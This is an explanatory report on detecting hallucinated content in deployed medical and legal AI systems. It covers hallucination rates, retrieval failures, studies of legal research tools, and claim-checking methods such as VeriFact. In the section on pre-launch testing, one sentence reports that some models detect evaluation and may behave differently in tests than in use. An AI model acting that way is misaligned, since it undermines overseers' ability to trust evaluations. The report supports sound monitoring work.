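# Continuous monitoring of hallucinated content in deployed high-stakes AI systems

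## What is hallucinated content, and why look for it after a system is in use?

Hallucinated content is text that an AI model presents as fact although neither its sources nor the facts support it. The models discussed here are large language models, which write by predicting text piece by piece from patterns in a very large body of existing writing. Hospitals use them to summarize patients' records, lawyers to search case law, and police officers to draft reports. In each setting, an invented detail can look exactly like a real one. Continuous monitoring means looking for invented details for as long as the system is in use, counting them, and reporting the ones that matter.

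*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of hallucination. In May 2025 the researchers asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, dated 2005 at Harvard, and Llama a third, dated 2007 at MIT. All three titles and years were wrong (Kalai finished in 2001). None of the models searched the web, and none declined to answer. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date on each of three attempts, none in the right season.

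A hallucination in a medical summary can do more harm than a wrong dissertation title. Suppose a hospital's model summarizes a patient's record and writes "gallbladder removed in 2019" when the record mentions no operation. A doctor investigating the patient's stomach pain might then rule out gallstones. This example is made up, but *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-3 fabricated fluent prescriptions when given incomplete clinical prompts.

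### Unsupported, false and harmful

An unsupported claim is a single statement that the given source either contradicts or does not contain, though it may still be true. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) illustrates both cases with a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The answer "Charles Dickens" contradicts the source. Another answer names the right author and adds that the manuscript was complete in 1797, a detail that may well be correct but is not in the source.

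If a hospital summary written by a model lists a penicillin allergy that the patient has but nobody recorded, the model made a lucky guess, since it could not have got the allergy from the record. A check against the record will rightly flag the claim, because the doctor cannot trace it to a source and the model's next guess may be wrong.

In the opposite case, a claim is faithful to a source that is wrong. For example, a surgeon operates on a patient's right knee, a clerk types "left knee" in the record, and the summary repeats "left". The claim is false but grounded, meaning that a reader can trace it to specified source material. Software that compares the summary with the record will pass the claim, so only someone with other evidence, such as the surgeon or the patient, can catch the error.

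Whether a claim does harm is separate from whether it is supported or true, and depends on what somebody does with it. If a model invents the detail that a patient arrived by taxi, the claim is unsupported and false but probably changes nothing. A claim that faithfully copies the wrong knee from a patient's record could lead to an operation on that knee. A monitoring programme that counts only hallucinated claims would miss this copied error, although it would record the invented taxi.

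Researchers use the word "hallucination" loosely. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. In early papers, the word meant text unfaithful to a provided source. In later ones, it often meant text that is false about the world, and the strictest definitions also require the model to state the falsehood with confidence. Only 35% of the papers used such a definition. Of the 24 first authors the team surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

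This report counts content as hallucinated only if the model presents it as fact, so a hedged answer or an "I don't know" is not hallucinated, even when it is useless. The distinction matters for anyone who has to act on the output, because a reader is more likely to look up the date after reading "I am not sure, but possibly 2019" than after reading "Removed in 2019."

Omission is a different error from hallucination. A summary can leave out a patient's penicillin allergy while every sentence in it is true and traceable, and a checker that examines each sentence will find nothing wrong. The rates of the two errors can also change independently. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, the model scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the new model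 was more likely to leave out key facts.

### Why language models guess

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. No step in this process looks up a fact. If the text so far is "The patient's gallbladder was removed in", the model is likely to write a year next, whether or not the patient's record contains one.

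One might expect better training data to fix this. Kalai and colleagues prove that it would not, at least for a base model, the product of the first training stage, in which the model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text. Their argument links writing to a simpler task, that of telling valid statements from errors. Mix valid statements half and half with random wrong ones, and use the language model as a classifier: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The share of mistakes this classifier makes then limits how good the model can be at writing:

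error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − (number of valid statements ÷ number of wrong ones) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the probability that the model assigns to all the statements above the threshold and their probability in the training text. The standard training objective pushes δ towards zero, so it usually reduces the lower bound on the error rate only slightly.

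Birthdays illustrate the formula. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, there are 364 wrong dates for the one right date, so the middle term is close to zero. The classifier can do no better than chance, so its error rate is about one half. Doubling that gives about one, so a model that names a date will nearly always name a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues also show that, for facts like these that follow no pattern, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can learn Einstein's birthday because it appears so often. The details of a private patient's history are much more like the obscure birthdays, so when the record lacks a detail, the model can only make a plausible guess.

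A model could avoid all of these errors by abstaining, which means answering "I don't know". Developers could teach this in post-training, the second training stage, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field scores models discourages it. Under right-or-wrong marking, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earns none. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, and abstaining earns nothing. Of ten widely used benchmarks the researchers examined, nine marked answers strictly right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric might still rank an "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

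The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target in each question's instructions, telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so the expected score for answering is positive exactly when confidence exceeds *t*. If *t* is 90%, a mistake loses 9 points. A model that is 80% confident should then abstain, because its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. At 95% confidence, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so the model should answer.

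The incentive to guess can be proved in a line or two, but how much real hallucination it explains is unclear. It is plausible that developers tune their models towards these scores closely enough to produce the guessing, but a list of ten scoring rules cannot establish that. Human preference may be a second cause. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a plausible fabrication can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance. Using another language model as the grader makes this worse.

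A stronger claim is that hallucination is unavoidable in principle. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can give the right answer to every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a non-hallucinating system is easy to build from a fixed list of questions and answers plus a calculator, if it outputs "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because "I don't know" counts as a failure to match the right answer under Xu's standard but as good behaviour under Kalai's. Kalai's standard seems the more useful one for a hospital, since a doctor who gets no answer will go back to the record. There is also some reason for optimism, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty.

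### How often current models guess

Recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in health, law, business, software and other fields, run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm introduced the test in November 2025 because, it argued, marking without a penalty for wrong answers rewards models for attempting every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025), which is close to Kalai's argument. At that time, all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

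The firm defines the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect, partial and unattempted answers. Because the rate excludes correct answers, it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to answer correctly, but not how often it fails.

In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

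The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator is only the questions a model did not answer correctly. Out of 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58 right. Its 11% rate applies to the other 42, so it answers roughly 5% of all the questions wrongly. Claude Fable 5.2, the most knowledgeable model on the list, gets 79 right and has the highest net score, 67. That score is in effect right answers minus wrong ones, so Fable gives about 12 wrong answers. Out of the remaining 21 questions, that is a hallucination rate of around 57%. Fable answers wrongly more than twice as often as Carbon, but it also answers correctly far more often.

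Which of the two is better depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. If a wrong answer cancels one right answer, Fable wins by 67 to 54. Under Kalai's 90% rule, where a mistake loses nine points, Fable would fall to about minus 29, while Carbon would stay positive at about 16. This is a little unfair to Fable, which might well have abstained more if the instructions had stated such a penalty. Some test designers have already moved to harsher marking. Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark of 120 private tasks with the legal software company Harvey, in which work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

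An even wider gap appeared in September 2026 between published hallucination rates for GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI first gave the rate as 4.2% in its launch post, then changed it to 2% about three hours later. That same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the rate at 51%. Both organisations found the model an improvement on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 9.4% on OpenAI's revised measure and 92% on Artificial Analysis's. Their rates for Astra differ by a factor of about 25, so they must have been measuring different things. A hallucination rate should always be given with its unit, whether that is per claim, per sentence, per output or per question.

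These percentages do not apply to a hospital ward, because AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall, whereas a system that summarises records receives the record as part of its input. Hospitals that have measured such systems report their own rates. The tendency to make up missing information also occurs in hospital systems, as does the variation in that tendency between models.

### Why a test before launch is not enough

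In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation, and monitoring as "any type of measurement, potentially 'continuous,'" including tracking, evaluation and data collection. The definition of monitoring is loose enough that a yearly audit of fifty discharge letters would satisfy it.

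To prepare the survey, the NIST team started with 23 papers and followed citations and participants' suggestions until it had 87. It held three workshops in April and May 2025, which drew about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks into six categories of monitoring and a long list of difficulties. The survey is good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but it does not show how well any monitoring method works, and the report describes best practices and validated methods as "nascent".

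Rao and colleagues consider tests before launch valuable but limited, because they are mostly done in controlled settings. Real users ask things that no tester thought of. The records also change when, for example, a hospital adopts a new template or a department starts scanning its notes as images, and the model then receives input unlike anything in the test set.

Suppliers also replace the model underneath a product, and figures from Artificial Analysis suggest this can change the hallucination rate considerably. Between October and November 2026 the rate for OpenAI's top model rose from 50% to 59% on the same test, and Google's move from Argon to Carbon raised its rate from 4% to 11% even as accuracy rose by ten points. A change of settings may be enough to shift the rate, since Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11% with high reasoning effort and 4% with medium. A hospital that tested one configuration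 in spring and runs another in autumn has therefore not tested its current system for hallucinations.

Even with everything held fixed, the output varies because most systems choose each token partly at random. Kim and colleagues ran questions through a Llama model under several sampling settings and got identical wording only 34% of the time. The verdict on the answer agreed in 85% of comparisons, so much of the variation was harmless rephrasing, but not all of it. One clean run before launch therefore cannot rule out an error on the next. Rao and colleagues warn that some models have detected that they were under evaluation and may behave differently in a test than in use.

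Monitoring is done in layers, each meant to catch errors that the earlier ones miss. First, the system should receive the right record, complete and current, because no later check against that record can fix it. Software then compares each claim in the output with the source before anyone reads the text. Next, a person reviews the draft and signs it. Because reviewers get tired and software misses some errors, a separate team closely audits a random sample of finished documents, which also lets it estimate how many errors got through. The last layer is incident reports, which cover errors that someone discovers only later, sometimes after they have caused harm.

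### How good is a check?

Any checker of a system's output, whether software or a person, misses some errors and flags some sound claims. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the checker flags, and specificity is the share of sound claims that it leaves unflagged. The counts below are invented and describe a checker that examines 1,000 claims, 20 of which are unsupported.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
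|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound claims | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity here is 90% (18 of 20) and specificity is 95% (931 of 980). Both are high, but only 18 of the 67 flags, about 27%, point to a real error. Sound claims outnumber unsupported ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 5% of them produces 49 false alarms. As the underlying system improves, a larger share of the reviewer's time therefore goes to false alarms. If 200 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same checker would raise 180 correct flags and 40 false ones, so 82% of its flags would be right.

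Operators can adjust the threshold on most checkers. Lowering it catches more of the 20 errors but adds to the 49 false alarms. A supplier who quotes only sensitivity therefore tells the buyer very little, because a checker that flags every claim has 100% sensitivity.

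## How far does answering from retrieved sources prevent hallucination?

The first layer, giving the model the right record, is usually retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, so that the model can answer from them instead of from memory. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three legal research tools, including one from LexisNexis, and found that RAG reduces hallucination but does not end it. Sellers of such tools had once advertised RAG as a cure, and the paper quotes a LexisNexis promise of "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The errors that remain with RAG can also be harder to spot, because a wrong answer now often comes with a genuine source.

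### From documents to citations

Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's system whether a patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner. A note from 2019 records starting the drug and a note from 2024 records stopping it, so the right answer is no. The system can go wrong at seven steps.

Retrieval begins by splitting documents into passages, because whole documents are too long to search precisely. For *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) split a reference book on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, into 4,876 passages of at most 512 tokens each. A badly placed cut can separate a statement from its qualification. If "warfarin 5 mg daily" ends one passage and "stop before surgery" begins the next, a search may find only the first. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) describe STARA, a research tool that reduces this risk by attaching to each legal provision the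 definitions and cross-references it depends on.

Next, the software indexes the passages. It typically turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and stores it with labels such as the patient, the date or the court. Later steps can't find a document that isn't in the index. If the 2024 note is a scanned letter that nobody converted to text, the system can use only the 2019 note. Wrong labels are arguably worse, because a note filed under another patient's number can lead to a well-cited answer about the wrong person.

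The system also turns the question into an embedding and looks for the nearest passages, which are not always the relevant ones. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It offered a real case by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff's name was Luther. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term.

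The system then ranks the passages and keeps the top few. The 2019 note may well come first, because it discusses warfarin at length while the 2024 note mentions it once. Court rulings also go out of date. In response to a test query about abortion law, Lexis+ AI gave a standard that the US Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. It cited a real case that still stood but described the old standard.

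Next, the system assembles the context, the text that the model will receive. If the passages exceed the length limit, the system leaves some out, possibly including the 2024 note. The question can lose detail too. Westlaw's tool for comparing state laws accepts only 300 characters, so Afane and colleagues had to condense the definitions that came with their questions.

When the model generates an answer, the retrieved passages make some next tokens more likely, but the model can still depart from them. For example, Westlaw's research tool retrieved a passage in which a company announced that it would recognize players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life. The tool attributed that position to the court. In another answer, it stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held. Finally, the system attaches citations, which can point to the wrong passage or to one that does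 not support the claim.

### The Stanford study of legal research tools

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, on 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they could not later select the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or time, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The team scored the answers by hand. Another scorer independently rated 48 answers and agreed with the original verdict 85% of the time.

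Each answer was scored as a whole. It counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave a correct answer without citations.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

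GPT-4, answering without any documents, hallucinated more often than Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw. Ask Practical Law AI's 17% rate makes it look more reliable than it was, because it searched only articles by in-house lawyers and often had no answer to give. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. Westlaw's 33% rate is partly due to its longer answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI and so had more chances to include a false statement.

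The tools displayed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could estimate what caused the hallucinations. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's, so a better search engine would have helped Lexis+ AI more. Westlaw more often retrieved useful documents but misinterpreted them, with reasoning errors in 61% of its hallucinated answers. These are informed guesses, since nobody outside the companies could see exactly which text the models received.

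Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and do not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. The products have also changed since the study. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that it predates Lexis' Protégé (January 2025) and Westlaw's CoCounsel (August 2025).

### What later tests found

Later tests used different questions and scoring, so their figures do not show a trend. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 research questions to three specialist legal tools, to ChatGPT with web search, and to lawyers working without generative AI. The specialist tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher on average for the quality of their citations. All four products beat the lawyers overall, but scores fell by an average of 14 points when a question involved more than one jurisdiction.

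The Vals AI results are encouraging, but vendors could withdraw their products before publication, and at least one participant is a Vals AI customer. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that the market leaders are also missing.

Afane and colleagues tested the market leaders on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about US states' unemployment insurance laws. Westlaw's survey tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool reported laws where there were none, for example by treating rules on child support deductions as authority to recover food stamp debts. Lexis+ AI instead missed laws that did exist, finding only 29% of those on the answer key.

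STARA scored 83%, or 92% after the researchers rechecked its apparent errors. The answer key came from a survey by US Department of Labor attorneys, and 135 of the 181 laws that STARA seemed to have wrongly reported were real laws missing from that survey. Some of the researchers helped build STARA, and the team did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so 83% is the fairer figure for comparison. Correction would probably not have raised Westlaw's score much, because only five of the 47 apparent false positives that the team checked were right.

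Newer research systems do better on some measures. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, evaluated eight of these on the EU's data protection law and a French-language civil code. The best system overall combined GPT-5 with ordinary keyword search. On data protection questions, only 1.5% of its claims were hallucinated, but its answers averaged about 18 claims each, so 20% of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. On civil law, it hallucinated in 8% of answers to the benchmark's questions and 34% of answers to new questions written by a legal expert.

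Das and colleagues conclude that the fresh questions confirm their main trends. The increase from 8% to 34% seems at least as important, as does GPT-4's rate of only 10% on the fresh civil law questions with the same search. A firm that chose its system based on the benchmark result could have picked the wrong one. The paper's separate count of contradicted claims is hard to use because, for several systems, it gives a higher answer-level rate than the count that should include those claims.

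Better retrieval led to more correct answers and less invented content in a test by Butler and Butler, who paired three embedding models with two language models and asked each pair 100 questions. The best embedding model found the right passage 86% of the time, against 52% and 53% for the others, and raised the share of correct answers from about 75% to 94%. The retrieved passages supported 97% of GPT-5.2's answers with the best embedding model but only 82% with the worst. Butler and Butler work for Isaacus, which makes the best-performing model, so the size of its lead needs independent confirmation. The link between poor retrieval and invented content is plausible even without that confirmation, because it fits the guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe.

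Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested what models do when the right source is missing. Each question showed a passage from a US court opinion and asked which of several rulings it was citing. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct ruling with a similar one and made "none of these" the right answer. Six language models still picked a ruling in 38% to 86% of those questions. A model called Jev, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%. But Jev also wrongly chose "none" in 26% of the questions that did have a correct ruling, compared with under 8% for each of the language models.

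Demir halved the best language model's wrong citations by accepting its answer only when one of these probability models agreed, but this sent more questions to a person. The test probably overstates the problem for the best current systems, because it used mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, and the multiple-choice format may itself encourage models to pick an answer. Still, it suggests that a deployer should not count on a model to notice that the search has failed.

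Errors from the newer commercial products have also reached the courts. In April 2026, a US federal appeals court found errors in a brief whose author had used CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026).

### Does the citation exist, support the claim, and explain it?

A promise of "hallucination-free linked citations" can mean only that each citation leads to a real document, which software can check with a simple lookup. Magesh and colleagues observe that a tool could keep such a promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer.

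It is harder to tell whether a cited document supports the claim. A tool might correctly write that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning. Demir reports that a public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 933 of which involve a real authority cited for something it does not support. An entailment check, which tests whether a passage supports a claim, can catch many such errors.

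Even when the cited text supports a claim, that may not be enough. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the source must also have the right jurisdiction, date and legal status for the claim. A medical summary that accurately cites the 2019 warfarin note has the same kind of problem.

A system may not have used the source it cites, because it can write a claim from memory and then look for a document to attach. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, which appeared only in the search results below the answer. They suspected that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out cases that Westlaw had flagged as bad law, which would leave readers without a citation for the claims they most needed to check.

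A deployer can test whether a claim depends on the cited passage by removing the passage and running the question again several times. If the model keeps making the same claim, it did not need the passage. The claim may still be true, but the citation does not show where the model got it.

### Scout, a design that makes checking easier

Duke University's health system built a tool called Scout that answers clinicians' questions from a patient's record and links each claim to its source. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, describes how a coordinating model plans the task and calls on smaller agents to fetch notes, laboratory results and other data. Each item keeps its record ID through to the final answer. For a claim from a note, the reader can open an "evidence card" showing the relevant passage. The ID is better evidence than a citation added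 afterwards because it shows that the system fetched the item before writing the answer, although it does not prove that the model relied on that item.

In the trial, 20 staff from seven specialties each completed ten cases, five with Scout and five with the ordinary record system. Scout cut the average time from 9.7 minutes to 6.0, including any time spent checking its output. Senior physicians, who did not know which method had produced each document, rated the Scout versions about as accurate and somewhat more complete. Participants felt they had performed slightly worse with Scout. The trial compared Scout with no AI, so it did not measure how much the links helped, which would require comparing Scout with and without them.

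Gao and colleagues also checked all 187 claims in five of Scout's outputs by hand. Six lacked proper support. Some relied on old information that a newer note contradicted, others put symptoms in the wrong category, and two were true but lacked a suitable citation. All six had some basis in the record. Five outputs are too few to estimate a reliable error rate, but Scout's errors were mostly mistakes about real entries, and so seem different from those of a model working from memory.

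### What a deployer can watch

Several by-products of retrieval are easy to record for every answer. One is the share of searches that come back empty. An embedding search always returns the nearest passages, however distant, so the deployer has to set a minimum similarity below which a search counts as empty. If the share jumps from, say, 2% to 10% overnight, a source of documents has probably failed. It also helps to record what the system does after an empty search. In Vals AI's test, ChatGPT reported eight times that it could not find the right documents, and it sometimes answered from its own knowledge anyway.

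The age of the retrieved sources can reveal a stale index, especially if the deployer compares the newest passage retrieved with the newest document in the record. In the warfarin example, the gap would be five years. But an old source is often the right one, for example when the question is about a childhood operation, and a recent note may have copied an old mistake.

The share of a patient's record that the system read indicates how much it may have missed. One summary tool from Epic, a supplier of hospital record software, read only a small share of patients' notes. A high share is only partly reassuring, because a model can still misread a note it receives.

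Deployers can also track the share of claims whose citations lead to a real document that the system retrieved. A sudden fall in this share after an update suggests a fault in the citing step. Even a steady 100% doesn't show that the documents support the claims.

None of these signals measures truth, because they track how text got from the record to the answer without checking the answer against the facts about the patient or the law. Even a perfect check that the retrieved passages support each answer would miss some wrong answers. When Butler and Butler paired Gemini 3.1 Pro with an OpenAI embedding model, the passages supported 96 of the 100 answers, but only 77 answers were correct, so at least 19 were supported but wrong. The search had found the right passage for only 52 of the 100 questions.

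## How can software check an answer against its sources?

The standard way to check an answer is to split it into claims, find evidence relevant to each claim, test whether the evidence supports it, combine the verdicts into a score, and act on the result. Researchers call this "decompose-then-verify". *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) applies it to free-form medical answers.

### Checking a discharge summary, step by step

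Suppose a model drafts this summary for a patient leaving hospital: "The patient came in with pneumonia. He received ceftriaxone and had a bronchoscopy. He went home on metoprolol 50 mg twice a day." Ceftriaxone is an antibiotic, a bronchoscopy is a camera examination of the airways, and metoprolol is a heart drug.

The first step, claim decomposition, splits the text into short statements that software can check one at a time. The second sentence has to become two claims, because only half of it is true. The software also replaces "he" with "the patient" so that each claim makes sense on its own.

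Next, the software searches the record using each claim as the query and collects the closest passages. An entailment check then tests whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or do not address it.

| Claim | Closest evidence in the record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The patient came in with pneumonia | Admission note: pneumonia in the right lung | Supported |
| The patient received ceftriaxone | Drug chart: ceftriaxone for five days | Supported |
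| The patient had a bronchoscopy | Chest X-ray report, with no mention of a bronchoscopy | Not addressed |
| The patient went home on metoprolol 50 mg twice a day | Discharge prescription: metoprolol 25 mg twice a day | Contradicted |

The score is usually the share of claims that the source supports, here two out of four, or 50%. FActScore, a method that Min and colleagues published in 2023 and tested on biographies, works this way. Such scores are easy to compare across documents, but they weight all errors equally. An invented taxi ride lowers a summary's score as much as a doubled dose, so the deployer also needs rules about which errors matter.

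Suppose the hospital doesn't allow a draft with a contradicted dose to reach a doctor. The system sends the draft and the prescription back to the model for a rewrite. The new draft has "25 mg", and the software rechecks every claim, because a rewrite can introduce errors into sentences that were correct. The score is now 75%. Under a second rule, the system marks any procedure missing from the record for the doctor to check, since staff sometimes forget to record a real one. The doctor confirms that there was no bronchoscopy, deletes the claim and signs the draft. The record supports all three remaining claims, so the final score is 100%.

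### Where the steps can fail

Splitting an answer into claims can itself create errors. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for hospital records that uses a language model for both splitting and judging. One summary listed several tests, including a chest X-ray and an echocardiogram, that together showed no sign of various conditions. The software turned this into a claim that the echocardiogram showed no infection around the eye, which makes no sense because an echocardiogram is an ultrasound of the heart.

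Splitting also takes a lot of computation. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), a FActScore biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, so checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 entailment checks. *MiniCheck* found that checking whole sentences instead did not reduce accuracy.

The case for splitting text into claims is stronger in hospitals, where doctors often write in fragments, questions and instructions. Chung and colleagues found that 19.8% of the sentences in doctors' own summaries made no checkable statement. When a language model rewrote the same text as atomic claims, each stating a single fact, the share fell to 0.4%.

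Retrieval mattered more than any other setting varied in the VeriFact tests. When one configuration retrieved five facts from the patient's record per claim, its verdicts matched clinicians' on 70.9% of atomic claims. With 50 facts, they matched on 88.8%, and agreement was still rising when the team reached the limit of its hardware. A checker that retrieves too little of the record will flag true claims because it has not found the evidence for them.

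The entailment check can give a different verdict when the same evidence is listed in a different order. One claim stated that a patient became confused after taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. When the software listed the retrieved facts by relevance, the judge rejected the claim because doctors had attributed the confusion to an infection. When the software listed them by date, the judge accepted the claim, citing a nurse's note that the patient had swapped the drugs. The second verdict looks wrong, since the nurse recorded the swap but did not attribute the confusion to it.

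### Four kinds of checker

Small entailment models judge whether a document supports a claim, reading one claim and one document at a time. *MiniCheck* trained one on documents written by GPT-4. Some documents supported a claim only if the reader combined two sentences, and others left out one of those sentences so that they no longer supported it. The resulting 770-million-parameter model matched GPT-4's accuracy across ten datasets at one four-hundredth of the cost, by 2024 prices.

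MiniCheck passes a claim if any single document supports it. This rule is risky for patient records, where a newer note may supersede an older one. In the earlier warfarin example, the 2019 note supports "The patient takes warfarin", so the claim would pass even though the 2024 note records that the patient stopped taking the drug.

Token-level detectors read the source, the question and the whole answer, then label each token of the answer as supported or not. In *Token-Level Truth*, vLLM, a project that develops software for running language models, describes its detector, HaluGate. In its example, a database gives the Eiffel Tower's dates as 1887–1889 and its height as 330 metres, but the model answers "1950" and "500 meters", and the detector marks both phrases. A second small model then compares each phrase with the source, rates a contradiction as more severe than a claim missing from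 the source, and drops the flag if the source supports the phrase.

By vLLM's own measurements, HaluGate typically adds about 76 milliseconds, and longer sources take more time. Without a source to check against, it can only label the answer as unverified. Newer detectors can read more at once. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) presents one that accepts 32,768 tokens, including the answer, and names the type of each error. A typical patient in the VeriFact study had 25 notes averaging about 375 words, or roughly 12,500 tokens in all, which would fit. Many real records are longer because they include notes from ordinary wards and clinics, which the study's data left out.

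A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output. It can read a claim with its evidence, or a whole document, and give a reason for its verdict. It is slower than the small models but more flexible, because it can also combine facts from several notes. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, cites one that took 22 seconds to grade a summary, compared with about ten minutes for physicians.

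Exact checks compare a specific item with a database or a rule. Software can look up a case number in a court database or test whether a dose is within the normal range. A range test would miss the metoprolol error above, because 50 mg is a normal dose, but comparing the summary with the prescription would catch it.

*DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) extends exact checks to claims written in ordinary sentences. Given the claim "patient was given a vasodilator", the software identifies the medical terms, and a language model writes a database query. The query searches the patient's medications for any drug that a medical reference lists as a vasodilator, and finds nitroprusside. The lookup is exact, but the model can still write the wrong query.

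| Checker | What it reads | Cost and delay | Typical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small entailment model | One claim and one document | Low cost, short delay | Evidence spread over several documents; newer notes that overrule older ones |
| Token-level detector | Sources, question and answer together | Low cost, a fraction of a second | Evidence beyond its length limit; errors unlike those in its training data |
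| Model judge | A claim with its evidence, or a whole document | Highest cost, often several seconds or more | Varies widely with the model, the prompt and the subject |
| Exact check | A number, name, date or code | Very low cost, almost no delay | Most free text; wrong values that obey the rule |

A sensible way to combine these methods is to run exact checks on every dose and citation first, then run a low-compute detector on the rest, and use the model judge only for doubtful cases.

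### VeriFact and the clinicians

VeriFact is one of the most thoroughly documented checkers for hospital records. To test it, Chung and colleagues used the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care data from a Boston hospital. Each patient had two summaries of the hospital stay, one written by the original doctor and one by the language model Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers split the summaries into sentences and, separately, into atomic claims, which gave 13,290 statements in total.

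Three clinicians judged each statement against the patient's notes. "Supported" meant that the notes fully backed it, "Not Supported" that they contradicted it or backed only part of it, and "Not Addressed" that they did not mention it. The majority verdict became the reference answer, and further clinicians settled the 478 three-way splits. The 25 clinicians in the first round were all co-authors of the study and did not know whether a doctor or a model had written each statement. The work took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per verdict.

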